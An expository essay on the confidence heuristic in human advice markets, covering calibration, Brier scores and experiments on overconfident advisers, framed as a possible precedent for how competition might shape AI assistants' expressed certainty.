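# The confidence heuristic in human advice markets as a precedent for AI assistants

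## The confidence heuristic and the argument drawn from it

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating an adviser's expressed confidence as evidence that the adviser is accurate or expert. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, mostly with human advisers such as financial advisers, eyewitnesses and partners in laboratory games. People who know more about a question usually feel surer of their answer, so the habit is often sensible for a listener with nothing else to go on. But an adviser who sounds surer than the evidence justifies can also look more expert than a careful rival, and may earn more as a result where advisers compete for customers or audiences.

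AI assistants also give advice, state it with more or less certainty, and compete for users. If human markets for advice have favoured overconfident sellers, the market for AI assistants might do the same. How well the precedent applies depends on several separate claims, and on distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse. Here, the adviser is the person or system that gives a judgement, and the advisee is whoever decides whether to use it.

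### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence is how likely an adviser says a claim is to be true. Accuracy is how often the adviser's claims are right. Calibration is how closely the two match. A well-calibrated adviser is right about 70% of the time on claims made with 70% confidence. Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than one's accuracy warrants.

Suppose two advisers predict whether certain stocks will rise or fall. They make the same predictions, and 70% of them are correct. The cautious adviser states 70% confidence in every prediction, and the bold adviser states 95%. The cautious adviser is therefore calibrated, while the bold one is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

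The Brier score measures the difference. It is the average, over all calls, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the call was right, 0 if it was wrong). A lower score is better.

| | Cautious adviser (70%) | Bold adviser (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Penalty for a right call | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for a wrong call | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
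| Expected Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

In general, an adviser who is right with probability p and always states q has an expected score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is 0.21 for both advisers. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.25², or 0.0625, for the bold adviser. This penalty is zero only when q equals p, so an adviser whose pay depends on the Brier score does best by stating an honest probability. Few advisers are paid this way. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that many professionals are rewarded when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

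A buyer who only counts correct calls sees no difference between the two advisers. A buyer who keeps Brier scores needs a long record to tell them apart reliably, because the bold adviser scores better whenever more than 82.5% of the calls are correct. Luck alone produces that result about 15% of the time over ten calls and about 2% of the time over fifty.

Good calibration does not by itself make confidence informative. The cautious adviser says 70% every time, so a client cannot tell the strong calls from the weak ones. Another adviser might say 90% on half the calls and 50% on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but the expected Brier score falls to 0.17 and the client knows which calls to act on. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) use the term metacognitive sensitivity for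 how well confidence distinguishes right calls from wrong ones. They measure it as the correlation between confidence and correctness across trials, and treat it separately from calibration.

Sah and colleagues use "calibration" differently, for the general relation between confidence and accuracy. In their sense, an adviser who states about 30% and is wrong every time counts as well calibrated, because low confidence goes with low accuracy. On the definition used here, the same adviser is overconfident by about 30 points. A result about "calibrated" advisers may therefore concern either property, depending on the paper.

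"Overconfidence" has a similar problem. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found three meanings in the research literature. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, like a student who believes five quiz answers were right when only three were. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time. Moore and Healy note that overestimation and overprecision are the same for a single yes-or-no call, so the bold adviser shows both. Overplacement can occur without either, since an adviser might give accurate odds on every stock and still wrongly claim to be better than other advisers.

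The definition doesn't require dishonesty, and the bold adviser may believe the 95%. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves into higher confidence because it helps them persuade others. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). If Trivers is right, buyers who look for signs of lying will miss a good deal of overconfidence.

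### Where the term comes from

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a piece of game theory, without experiments. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the theory with two friends choosing between two restaurants. One friend has heard good reports of one restaurant, and the other knows nothing about either. Both want to eat together and have a good meal. The informed friend will probably speak with more confidence, so the other does well to defer, even without hearing the reasons.

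The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, given what they know, and that listeners find a message more persuasive the more confidently the speaker delivers it. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that when both assumptions hold, and the two parties want the same outcome but have different information, the heuristic reliably leads them to the best joint decision. Shared interests are essential. A used-car dealer may say with great confidence that a car will run for another five years, and may well know more about the car than the customer does. Pulford and colleagues still expect the customer to be unmoved, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the claim is true.

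Price and Stone did not know of the earlier paper when they came up with the same term, according to Pulford and colleagues. Their paper *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) tested a 1996 hypothesis of Yates and colleagues that people prefer advisers who make extreme confidence judgements. In Price and Stone's version of the heuristic, the advisee assumes that a more confident adviser knows more and gets more yes-or-no judgements right. The students in their experiments tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably well-calibrated one.

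Thomas and McFadyen's version describes partners, for whom deferring to confidence is close to optimal. Price and Stone's version describes someone choosing between advisers, as in a market, where the adviser's interests can diverge from the advisee's. An argument about markets therefore has to show that people still trust confidence outside the conditions that make it trustworthy, and they don't always do so. In the two-player games of *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (2025), where a player could profit from a partner's mistake, some of the less informed players rejected advice that was both correct and honest.

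### How researchers measure the use of advice

Most experiments on advice follow one pattern, which psychologists call the judge–advisor system. The advisee makes a numerical estimate, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate, and then may revise. The usual measure of the adviser's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

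Someone who first guesses 400 km, hears 600 km from an adviser and settles on 460 km has moved 60 of a possible 200 km, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the advisee ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright.

The 0.3 in this example is roughly typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Advisees moved 32% of the way towards advisers described in ways that suggested low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who seemed to be of high quality. When two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them (a weight of 0.5) usually beats either one. So people tend to give advice too little weight, and a more confident adviser may sometimes help them by getting them to give it more. Whether this helps depends on whether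 the advice deserved more weight, which the measure cannot show.

The formula is also undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate and erratic when the two are close, so researchers often discard such trials. Influence also differs from reputation. In two experiments by Sah and colleagues, the weight of advice correlated with ratings of the adviser's credibility at only 0.44 and 0.20. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) points out that the vast majority of these studies do not involve advice in the ordinary sense of an opinion offered to help. Participants mostly see estimates that other people produced for some other purpose.

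The largest gap for an argument about markets is that the standard experiment assigns each advisee an adviser. It measures how far people follow the adviser they are given, while a market depends on which adviser they choose and whether they return. Experiments in which people choose or pay for advisers are more directly relevant, but there are fewer of them.

### What counts as an advice market

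"Advice market" here means any setting in which advisers compete for something that advisees or employers can give. Paid advisers, such as consultants and writers of investment newsletters, compete for money, commentators compete for attention, and professional analysts and forecasters compete for posts and promotion. These settings reward different things, and the two stock advisers would fare differently in each.

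Subscribers pay for a newsletter before anyone knows how the stocks will do. If they take the stated 95% at face value, they will choose the bold adviser. Television viewers may also prefer the bold adviser, even if none of them believe the 95%, because a firm prediction is more fun to watch than a hedged one. Advisers could then benefit from exaggerating even if audiences didn't use the confidence heuristic, so the popularity of confident pundits would be poor evidence that audiences mistake confidence for knowledge.

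The incentives in careers are harder to judge. An employer can keep records for years and could in principle pay advisers according to their Brier scores, in which case the cautious adviser would earn more. But employers often reward the best performer rather than everyone who performs well, which changes the incentive. Steve LeCompte, writing for an investment-research site, summarises a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler. In the model, forecasters rationally state more extreme probabilities when their reward depends on their rivals' accuracy as well as their own, so scoring the forecasts does not remove the exaggeration.

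AI assistants do not fit neatly into any one of these categories. A person may pay for a subscription or use a free service out of habit, and a firm may compare several systems before it signs a contract. Evidence from one kind of human market will apply to some of these cases better than others.

### The argument in four links

The case for treating human advice markets as a precedent runs as follows:

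1. Buyers read confidence as a sign of expertise, and so prefer the surer of two equally accurate advisers.
2. Competition for those buyers leads sellers to overstate their confidence.
3. Exposed errors and performance records do not correct the overstatement.
4. Users, firms and providers select AI assistants in a similar way.

Each of these can be false while the others are true.

Buyers may not all interpret confidence the same way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, at least when the situation is uncertain. Overstating confidence benefits an adviser only if it attracts more customers than it drives away, and that balance could differ between, say, retail investors and hospital purchasing committees.

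The existence of overconfident sellers is not enough to support the claim about competition, because people give ranges that are too narrow even when they have nothing to sell. Rivalry must add to this overconfidence, as Radzevick and Moore found it did in the experiments of *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011). Advisers may change what they say once they notice that certainty sells. The effect could also arise without anyone intending it, if advisers say what they always would have said and the cautious ones go out of business.

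The most disputed question is probably whether advisers' errors correct the market. One view, called the presumption of calibration, is that people assume an adviser's confidence is warranted until they see evidence against it, and then revise. If so, the bold adviser's advantage lasts only until the mistakes come to light. For that to happen, the outcome has to become known, the advisee has to be able to learn of it without too much effort or expense, and the original claim must have been definite enough to score. An adviser who said "very likely" rather than 95% keeps some plausible deniability, because they can say afterwards that they made no specific claim with high confidence. An advisee who does notice the errors also needs a better adviser to switch to.

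No amount of evidence about human advisers can establish the link to AI assistants. That link rests on commercial selection, the process by which purchases, continued use and providers' responses to them determine which assistants and traits spread. A consultant who hears that a rival won the contract can sound more certain at the next meeting. An assistant's manner comes from its training and its provider's decisions, so customers' preferences can change how certain it sounds only by influencing those decisions.

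Zonca and colleagues offer some evidence that people apply the heuristic to machines and that feedback alone does not correct it. Their participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from simulated advisers that they knew to be artificial, and they saw the right answer after every trial. They still gave too much weight to advisers with higher average confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate, and too little weight to differences in accuracy. But the advisers were simple programs built for one visual task, and participants worked with each in turn and could not drop one in favour of another.

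## Why confident advisers seem more expert

Someone hiring an adviser can rarely check beforehand how often that adviser is right, but can hear how sure the adviser sounds and infer accuracy from that. An adviser who sounds sure probably feels sure, and people tend to feel sure about subjects they know well, so the adviser probably knows this one. Advisers who know their subject are right more often, so this is a good one to hire.

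Any of these steps can fail. Advisers can sound surer than they feel, and people can feel sure about things they know little about. Knowledge helps only where outcomes are predictable. Someone who has followed a company for twenty years may do little better than a beginner at predicting whether its shares will rise next month.

Buyers may find an adviser more credible because of a confident tone, without reasoning about it. Sah and colleagues contrast this effortless shortcut with the presumption of calibration, which is a deliberate inference. Both lead to the same choice when the buyer knows nothing about the adviser's accuracy.

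### When the inference is sound

Suppose half of all advisers are experts, who are right 80% of the time, and half are novices, who are right 55% of the time. A buyer who picks at random gets advice that is right 67.5% of the time. Suppose also that experts sound sure 80% of the time and novices 40%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sure-sounding adviser is an expert is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

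The expected accuracy of a sure-sounding adviser is then 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 55%, or about 71.7%. An adviser who sounds unsure has only a 1/4 chance of being an expert, so their expected accuracy is about 61.3%. A buyer choosing between the two gains about ten percentage points of expected accuracy by hiring the sure-sounding one.

An adviser's confidence is a useful sign of expertise, but it justifies much less trust than the adviser claims. If a confident adviser claims to be 95% certain, the buyer should hire them but still expect nearly three in ten of their calls to be wrong.

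The cue works because novices sound sure less often than experts do. The next table changes only how often novices sound sure.

| How often novices sound sure | Chance that a sure-sounding adviser is an expert | Expected accuracy if the adviser sounds sure | Expected accuracy if the adviser sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 61.3% |
| 60% | 57.1% | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 50.0% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
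| 100% | 44.4% | 66.1% | 80.0% |

Buyers can't use confidence to identify experts when novices sound sure just as often. If novices always sound sure, only experts ever hesitate, so the buyer should hire the hesitant adviser. A buyer who keeps choosing the sure one still gets 66.1%, which is only slightly worse than picking at random. Buyers can therefore keep choosing confident advisers after this stops helping them, without losing enough on any single purchase to notice.

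Real advisers resemble the top row to varying degrees. Sah and colleagues cite studies in which confidence and accuracy rise together, others in which the link is weak, and some that found no link. They also point out that earlier experiments on persuasion let advisers express whatever confidence they naturally had. The confident advisers in those experiments were often more accurate, so the people who followed them may have been rational. To find out whether people also trust confidence that carries no information, an experimenter has to set confidence and accuracy separately.

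### Two advisers and 24 stocks

Price and Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser had judged how likely each of 24 fictional stocks was to rise in value. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser was overconfident but called the same number of stocks correctly.

In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. Wake Forest University's press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, reports that two thirds of participants would rather hire the overconfident adviser. If real clients split the same way, that adviser would have twice as many clients as an equally accurate but more moderate rival.

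In the second and third experiments, the extreme adviser's confidence made that adviser seem more knowledgeable to students. In the third, it also led them to think the adviser had got more calls right. Both beliefs were related to which adviser a student preferred. Price and Stone then fitted a quantitative model that assumes people use a confidence heuristic, and it captured the basic pattern of the results.

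The students' miscounting of correct calls does more damage than their preference for the confident adviser, which they could defend. In the earlier example of experts and novices, suppose one adviser who seemed confident and one who did not each call 16 of 24 stocks correctly. That record is somewhat more typical of a novice than of an expert, so it multiplies the odds of expertise by about 0.61 for both. The confident adviser is still an expert with probability 55%, against 17% for the other, so a buyer can reasonably use manner to break the tie when the record is this short. But the number of correct calls is a matter of fact, and the students miscounted it in the confident adviser's favour. Buyers who make this mistake cannot use a track record to correct their first impression, because the impression has already changed how they read the record.

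Another possible explanation is that the students were scoring the advisers badly rather than guessing at their expertise. Sah and colleagues observe that when a question has only two outcomes, an adviser can get close to the truth only by stating an extreme probability. In the earlier example, the cautious adviser always says 70%, the bold one always says 95%, and both are right on 70% of calls. The bold adviser misses the outcome by 5 points when right and 95 when wrong, an average of 32. The cautious adviser misses by 30 when right and 70 when wrong, an average of 42. Anyone who judges by the average miss will conclude that the bold adviser did better. The Brier score ranks the cautious adviser higher only because it squares each miss, which few people do in their heads.

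This would explain why, when a stock rises, a 95% forecast of the rise feels more correct than a 60% forecast, even though both count as one right call. It would also limit how far the result generalises, because much advice concerns quantities, such as a price or a completion date, and an adviser can be very sure of a middling estimate. Partly for this reason, Sah and colleagues had their own participants estimate people's weights.

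An adviser can also seem more confident, without exaggerating, by stating the probability of the more likely outcome. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), consumers who hear that a team has a 70% chance of winning judge the forecaster to be more confident, thorough and trustworthy than one who gives the team a 30% chance. The two forecasts are equally informative, since a 30% chance of winning is a 70% chance of not winning. But people judge a forecast by the probability it gives the named event, and mistake a low probability for doubt about the forecast itself.

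### A confident manner and certain advice

Price and Stone's extreme and moderate advisers differed only in the probabilities they gave. Outside the laboratory, people also convey confidence in how they talk about themselves. An adviser may say firmly that a team has a 57% chance of winning, or say hesitantly that it will win. A client might care only about the confident manner of the first statement, or only about the certainty of the second forecast.

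Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, varied the adviser's confidence and the certainty of the advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online predicted the results of basketball and baseball games on the day of play, and earned more for correct predictions. For each game they received advice from a different person. The researchers took the advice from well-calibrated betting markets, so it was always good. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

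The ratings depended heavily on the wording. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the main results:

| How the adviser put it | Rating, compared with a plain prediction such as "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" before the advice | Lower |
| "I am very confident that …" before the advice | Higher |
| "There is a 57% chance that …" | Higher |
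| "There is about a 57% chance that …" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that …" | About the same |
| "… will probably win the game" | Lower |

Participants also rated ranges no lower than single numbers, and they followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice. When people had to choose between an adviser who made flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances, about 82% chose the one who gave chances when that adviser came second, and 84% did when that adviser came first.

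A distinction in Lohre (2020) may explain much of this. Uncertainty can come from the adviser's lack of knowledge or from randomness in the world. "I am not sure" describes the adviser, while "a 57% chance" describes the game, and people know that baseball games are hard to predict. The distinction also fits the middling rating for "I am X% confident", which attaches a number to the adviser's own state of mind. It doesn't explain as well why participants marked down "probably" but did not object to "more likely", which means nearly the same thing. Perhaps "probably" sounds like a hedge from someone who has not worked out the odds, though these results can't settle it.

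Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. That goes further than their evidence allows, because they compared a probability with a flat prediction, whereas Price and Stone compared a high probability with a moderate one. A flat "the Cubs will win" is also an odd example of certainty, because sports fans often say such things without meaning 100%, and a listener may take it as a guess from someone who hasn't estimated the odds.

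Another result from the 2018 experiments gives some support to Price and Stone. In a laboratory study, people preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. In the post, the economist finds this puzzling and asks whether anyone would really prefer 95% to 100%, but suggests that a claim of 100% may lack credibility. If so, the two sets of experiments are compatible. People like an adviser to give a probability, and they like it to be high. An adviser who believes that a team has a 60% chance of winning then has no reason to say that it will win, but may still gain by saying 85%.

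### Best guesses with and without an interval

Many clients want advisers to predict a number rather than a winner. Advisers usually express uncertainty about a number with a confidence interval, which gives a range and the probability that the true value lies inside it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested whether adding a confidence interval makes advice less persuasive. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a prediction, such as how many points two American football teams would score combined. They then saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Some were also told that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if it was close.

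Adding an interval to the adviser's number made people slightly more likely to use the advice. The difference went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, people chose the adviser's number 33.1% of the time with the interval and 30.4% without it. When people predicted COVID-19 deaths in the United States, the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52. The gains were small, but an adviser who fears that an interval will drive clients away would expect losses. The adviser was a statistical model in most of the studies, but the interval also increased use of the advice in the two with a human adviser.

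Two features of the design limit what the result implies about overconfidence. Both groups saw a number labelled as a best guess or best prediction, which implies that it may be wrong, so the experiments did not compare an honest interval with a claim of certainty. They also did not include an adviser who gave too narrow an interval. In the final study, participants estimated how many of 100 people had given a particular answer to a survey question. Some saw a 75% interval, such as 50 to 62, and others a 95% interval, such as 46 to 66. Both raised the use of advice from about 35% to about 41%. But the two intervals express the same uncertainty, since a range has to be wider to contain the true value more often. An overconfident adviser would have claimed 95% confidence in the range from 50 to 62.

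Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations for the gain. The first is that an interval makes advice seem more accurate. In the survey-question study, participants rated the same best guess at about 5.7 on a nine-point accuracy scale when it came with an interval, against 5.4 without one. The second is that an interval shows people when their own guess is far off. Among participants whose guess fell outside the 75% interval, it raised the use of advice from 37% to 45%. Among those whose guess fell inside, use of advice fell from 25% to 23%, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The drop was clear in the COVID-19 study, where the weight of advice fell from 0.43 to 0.37 among people whose guess was already inside the interval. They may have taken the interval as permission to keep their own guess.

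Poor advisers can also benefit from giving an interval. In one baseball study, the "adviser" picked numbers at random between 13 and 26, and participants' own predictions were more accurate. Giving an interval still raised their use of the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another study, participants followed good advice more often than poor advice, but did not treat the interval differently in the two cases. When nobody checks whether the interval is right, an adviser can imitate this sign of intellectual honesty as easily as a confident voice.

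### Buyers who hear confidence as a warning

The results so far are averages, which can hide groups of buyers who respond in opposite ways. Palmeira and Heath sorted people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

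People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. Palmeira and Heath found this reversal both when people evaluated a single forecaster and when they chose between forecasters. Their examples covered financial advice, product performance and sport.

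The reflective reading uses the same Bayesian reasoning as the confidence heuristic, but with a different assumption about who sounds sure. When nobody can answer a question reliably, experts know that they should hedge, and novices may not. If experts and novices are equally common, and experts sound sure 30% of the time and novices 60%, a sure-sounding adviser has only a 1/3 chance of being an expert. When the answer is knowable, experts have good reason to sound sure, so confidence again suggests expertise. A reflective buyer therefore distrusts confidence only when the question seems unpredictable, and an adviser would need to judge how predictable such buyers think it is.

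Careful thinkers can also favor overconfident advisers. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Enjoying thought is different from being good at catching one's own first mistake, which may explain the conflict. But a firm can't assume it will see through overconfidence just because thoughtful people run its purchasing.

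Palmeira and Heath also found that, among advisers who make several predictions, those whose confidence varied between predictions seemed more expert. An adviser could even gain by lowering average confidence, if the variation increased enough. This seems to favor honest advisers, since anyone who can tell easy questions from hard ones will naturally be surer of some answers than others. The adviser described earlier, who says 90% on half the calls and 50% on the rest and is right at those rates, would deservedly benefit.

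However, variation in confidence is informative only if the adviser is right more often on the more confident calls. Suppose an adviser who is right 70% of the time on every call says 90% on a random half of them and 50% on the others. The expected Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.21 from saying 70% every time. Until the outcomes are known, a client cannot tell this adviser from one who is right more often when saying 90%.

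### How much false certainty is worth

It is well established that people rate advisers more highly when they sound confident. In the 2018 experiments, saying "I am not sure" greatly lowered an adviser's ratings when the advice was equally good. Honest advisers can also benefit from sounding confident. Someone who believes that a team has a 60% chance of winning can say so firmly, without an apology, and remain perfectly calibrated. Some careful advisers who lose clients to bolder rivals may be losing them because they sound apologetic, rather than because they state their uncertainty.

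The reward for false certainty is smaller and depends on the form it takes. Given the choice, most people preferred probabilities to flat predictions, at least for sport, where they know that upsets happen. For inflated probabilities, the best evidence is still Price and Stone's two-thirds figure, which comes from students judging fictional advisers on yes-or-no questions. Gaertig and Simmons did not test whether an adviser who firmly says 60% appeals to people as much as one who just as firmly says 85%. If the first adviser appeals less, honest advisers remain at a disadvantage however confidently they speak.

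## How competition pushes advisers to overstate their confidence

Advisers can notice that clients prefer whoever sounds surest. Anyone can easily adopt a confident tone, even without knowing the subject. Novices have the most to gain from doing so, because they hesitate more often than experts and lose work to them.

### How imitation spoils the cue

In the earlier example, experts are right 80% of the time and novices 55%, and 60% of all advisers sound sure. Suppose each buyer meets two advisers at random, hires whichever sounds surer, and tosses a coin if they sound the same. An adviser who sounds sure always beats a hesitant rival and wins half the coin tosses against other sure advisers. Such an adviser therefore wins 70% of the jobs they compete for, while a hesitant adviser wins 20%.

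Sounding sure therefore adds 50 percentage points to an adviser's chance of a sale, and it does so however many rivals have had the same idea. If a share s of rivals sound sure, the sure adviser wins with probability (1 − s) + s/2 and the hesitant one with probability (1 − s)/2. The difference is always 1/2, so nobody ever gains by going back to hesitating. The market might then change as follows:

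| | Experts who sound sure | Novices who sound sure | Experts' share of sales | Expected accuracy if the adviser sounds sure | Accuracy of the advice buyers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 40% | 60% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Novices match the experts | 80% | 80% | 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Novices always sound sure | 80% | 100% | 45% | 66.1% | 66.3% |
| Everyone always sounds sure | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

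In the third row, buyers pass over the hesitant advisers, who are all experts. They can win back sales only by dropping the hesitation. Once they do, every adviser sounds sure, so a confident adviser's expected accuracy is 67.5%, the same as that of an adviser picked at random. Novices have permanently gained ten points of market share from the experts, and buyers get slightly worse advice.

Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a confidence "arms race". If every candidate expresses as much confidence as possible, voters can learn nothing from it. Many of the usual signs of confidence, such as speaking first, interrupting, or using a loud voice, are easy to fake and don't commit the speaker to a claim that could later prove false.

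Confidence would stay informative if faking it cost advisers money, but clients seldom ask advisers to bet on what they say. Smith and Wooten (2013) recall in *Pundits* that the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of winning the 2012 presidential election. When a television pundit criticised the forecast, Silver publicly offered a $1,000 bet at even odds, with the loser paying the American Red Cross. Even odds appeal to anyone who thinks the chance is above 50%. To back a claim of 95%, an adviser would have to offer odds of 19 to 1. At those odds, the bold stock adviser from earlier, who says 95% and is right 70% of the time, would lose an average of $5 for every $1 that clients staked.

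Buyers could also stop trusting confidence once it no longer indicates ability, but one experiment suggests that they may be slow to do so. Moore and two colleagues told some people that they had done well on a maths test and others that they had done badly, to make them more or less confident about the next one. Observers then bet money on which group would do better. Moore and Bazerman report that the observers bet on the confident group even though they knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random. The two groups performed about equally well. The observers may have thought that confidence improves performance rather than reveals ability, but a buyer who makes either mistake will keep paying for confidence.

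Some buyers treat confidence as a warning, as reflective people did in Palmeira and Heath's experiments. When buyers choose between two advisers, the one who sounds sure still wins more work as long as fewer than half of buyers feel this way. Honest advisers do better when buyers have more advisers to choose from. Suppose that 30% of buyers prefer a hesitant adviser, and that each buyer meets four advisers, only one of whom hesitates. That adviser gets 30% of the work, compared with 25% if all four sounded sure. A careful adviser may therefore survive in a large market by serving the sceptics, even if most of the work goes to confident rivals.

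When buyers expect exaggeration and discount every adviser equally, even honest advisers may have to exaggerate to be understood. LeCompte suggests that investors should move gurus' stated probabilities towards 50%. If clients halve each probability's distance from 50%, they will treat an honest 70% as 60%. An adviser who believes 70% and wants clients to act on it then has to say 90%.

### Selling advice with and without rivals

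The model's assumption that advisers respond to what sells is hard to check in real markets, because overconfident people may be more likely to become advisers. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore instead ran experiments in which people sold advice with and without competitors.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces New Scientist's 2009 description of an experiment in which volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and earned cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen.

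The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start. As the rounds went on, advisers gave more and more precise answers.

In the second study, each adviser had no rivals and a single customer, who could take the advice or leave it. These advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell. But according to Crossing Wall Street, their answers did not become steadily more precise. Competition therefore increased overconfidence but was not its only cause.

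It makes sense that competition would push advisers to overstate their confidence, even though confidence helped sales in both studies. A lone adviser only has to seem more reliable than the customer's own guess. If the customer will buy from anyone who claims at least 60% confidence, an adviser who claims 65% makes the sale and would gain nothing by claiming 85%. With four advisers, the one who claims 65% could lose the sale to someone who claims 70%, who might in turn lose it to a third who claims 75%. Each adviser has a reason to exceed the highest claim so far, so the confidence needed to make a sale keeps rising.

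A narrower range is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose an adviser's guesses are normally distributed around the true weight with a standard deviation of 20 pounds. A range of 20 pounds either side of the guess will contain the true weight about 68% of the time, and a range of 10 pounds either side only 38% of the time. Halving the range to attract customers therefore raises the adviser's chance of being wrong from about 32% to 62%. Buyers in the later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

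The third study in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* used advisers of differing quality, and competition still drove overconfidence. This setup is closer to the example of experts and novices, because buyers have more to lose when some advisers are better than others. The result also suggests that the effect is not limited to cases where advisers have only confidence to offer.

These buyers had less information than most real clients do. They could not hear an adviser's reasons or look at any credentials, and the stated confidence was prominent. The experiments are good evidence that competition can increase overconfidence, but they don't measure the size of the effect among, say, management consultants.

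It is also unclear how much of the exaggeration is deliberate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) think some of it is sincere, because advisers are as prone as anyone else to trust their own estimates too much. But they cite research suggesting that advisers also exaggerate knowingly, because they expect to gain from it or fear they will lose out if they express uncertainty. The rise in precision over eight rounds looks more like a response to sales than a fixed habit, though advisers who keep finding buyers might sincerely become more confident.

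People who don't sell advice directly may feel similar pressure. The economist Charles Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers report single estimates and predictions without showing how uncertain they are. Economists often explain this practice as a response to incentives. After examining several justifications for it, Manski concludes that the practice has some appeal in limited contexts at most, and should not be the norm.

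### Predictions and followers on Twitter

A commentator needs an audience but does not have to persuade any particular client to act. Smith and Wooten suspected that audiences dislike uncertainty enough to accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a confident prediction. They tested this on sports predictions because a game's result shows, on a known date, whether the prediction was right, whereas someone who recommends a stock can always say that investors did not wait long enough.

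The study used Twitter because anyone can make predictions there, and people choose for themselves whom to follow. Television pundits, by contrast, might be confident because producers like confidence, whatever viewers want.

Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected more than a billion tweets, taking every one that contained a team's name, nickname or city. They used search patterns to find tweets that predicted a result, with rules to exclude phrases such as "will not destroy". About 1.6 million predictions remained.

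To measure confidence, the researchers used a published ranking of verbs by strength. They counted a tweet as confident if it said one team would "destroy" another, but not if it said "beat". They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, and as amateurs otherwise. They then estimated how follower counts varied with confidence and accuracy, after adjusting for account age, how often the owner tweeted and how much the owner engaged with other users.

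| | Followers if every prediction is right | Followers if every prediction is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | about 3.5% more | almost 17% more |
| Amateurs | about 7% more | almost 20% more |

These figures describe extremes that few people could reach. If the relationship is similar across the whole range, a professional who uses strong verbs in ten percentage points more of their predictions would have about 1.6% more followers, and one whose accuracy is ten points higher would have about 0.3% more. For someone with 100,000 followers, that is roughly 1,600 more followers for confidence and 300 more for accuracy. Confidence matters more in this comparison, but neither explains much about why some accounts are famous and others aren't.

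The verb measure is also only loosely related to how likely the writer thinks a win is. A fan who says the Tigers will destroy the Yankees may be predicting a large margin, or may just be excited. Someone who is 95% sure of a narrow win would probably write "beat" and count as unconfident. Strong verbs are more entertaining too, which could attract followers by itself.

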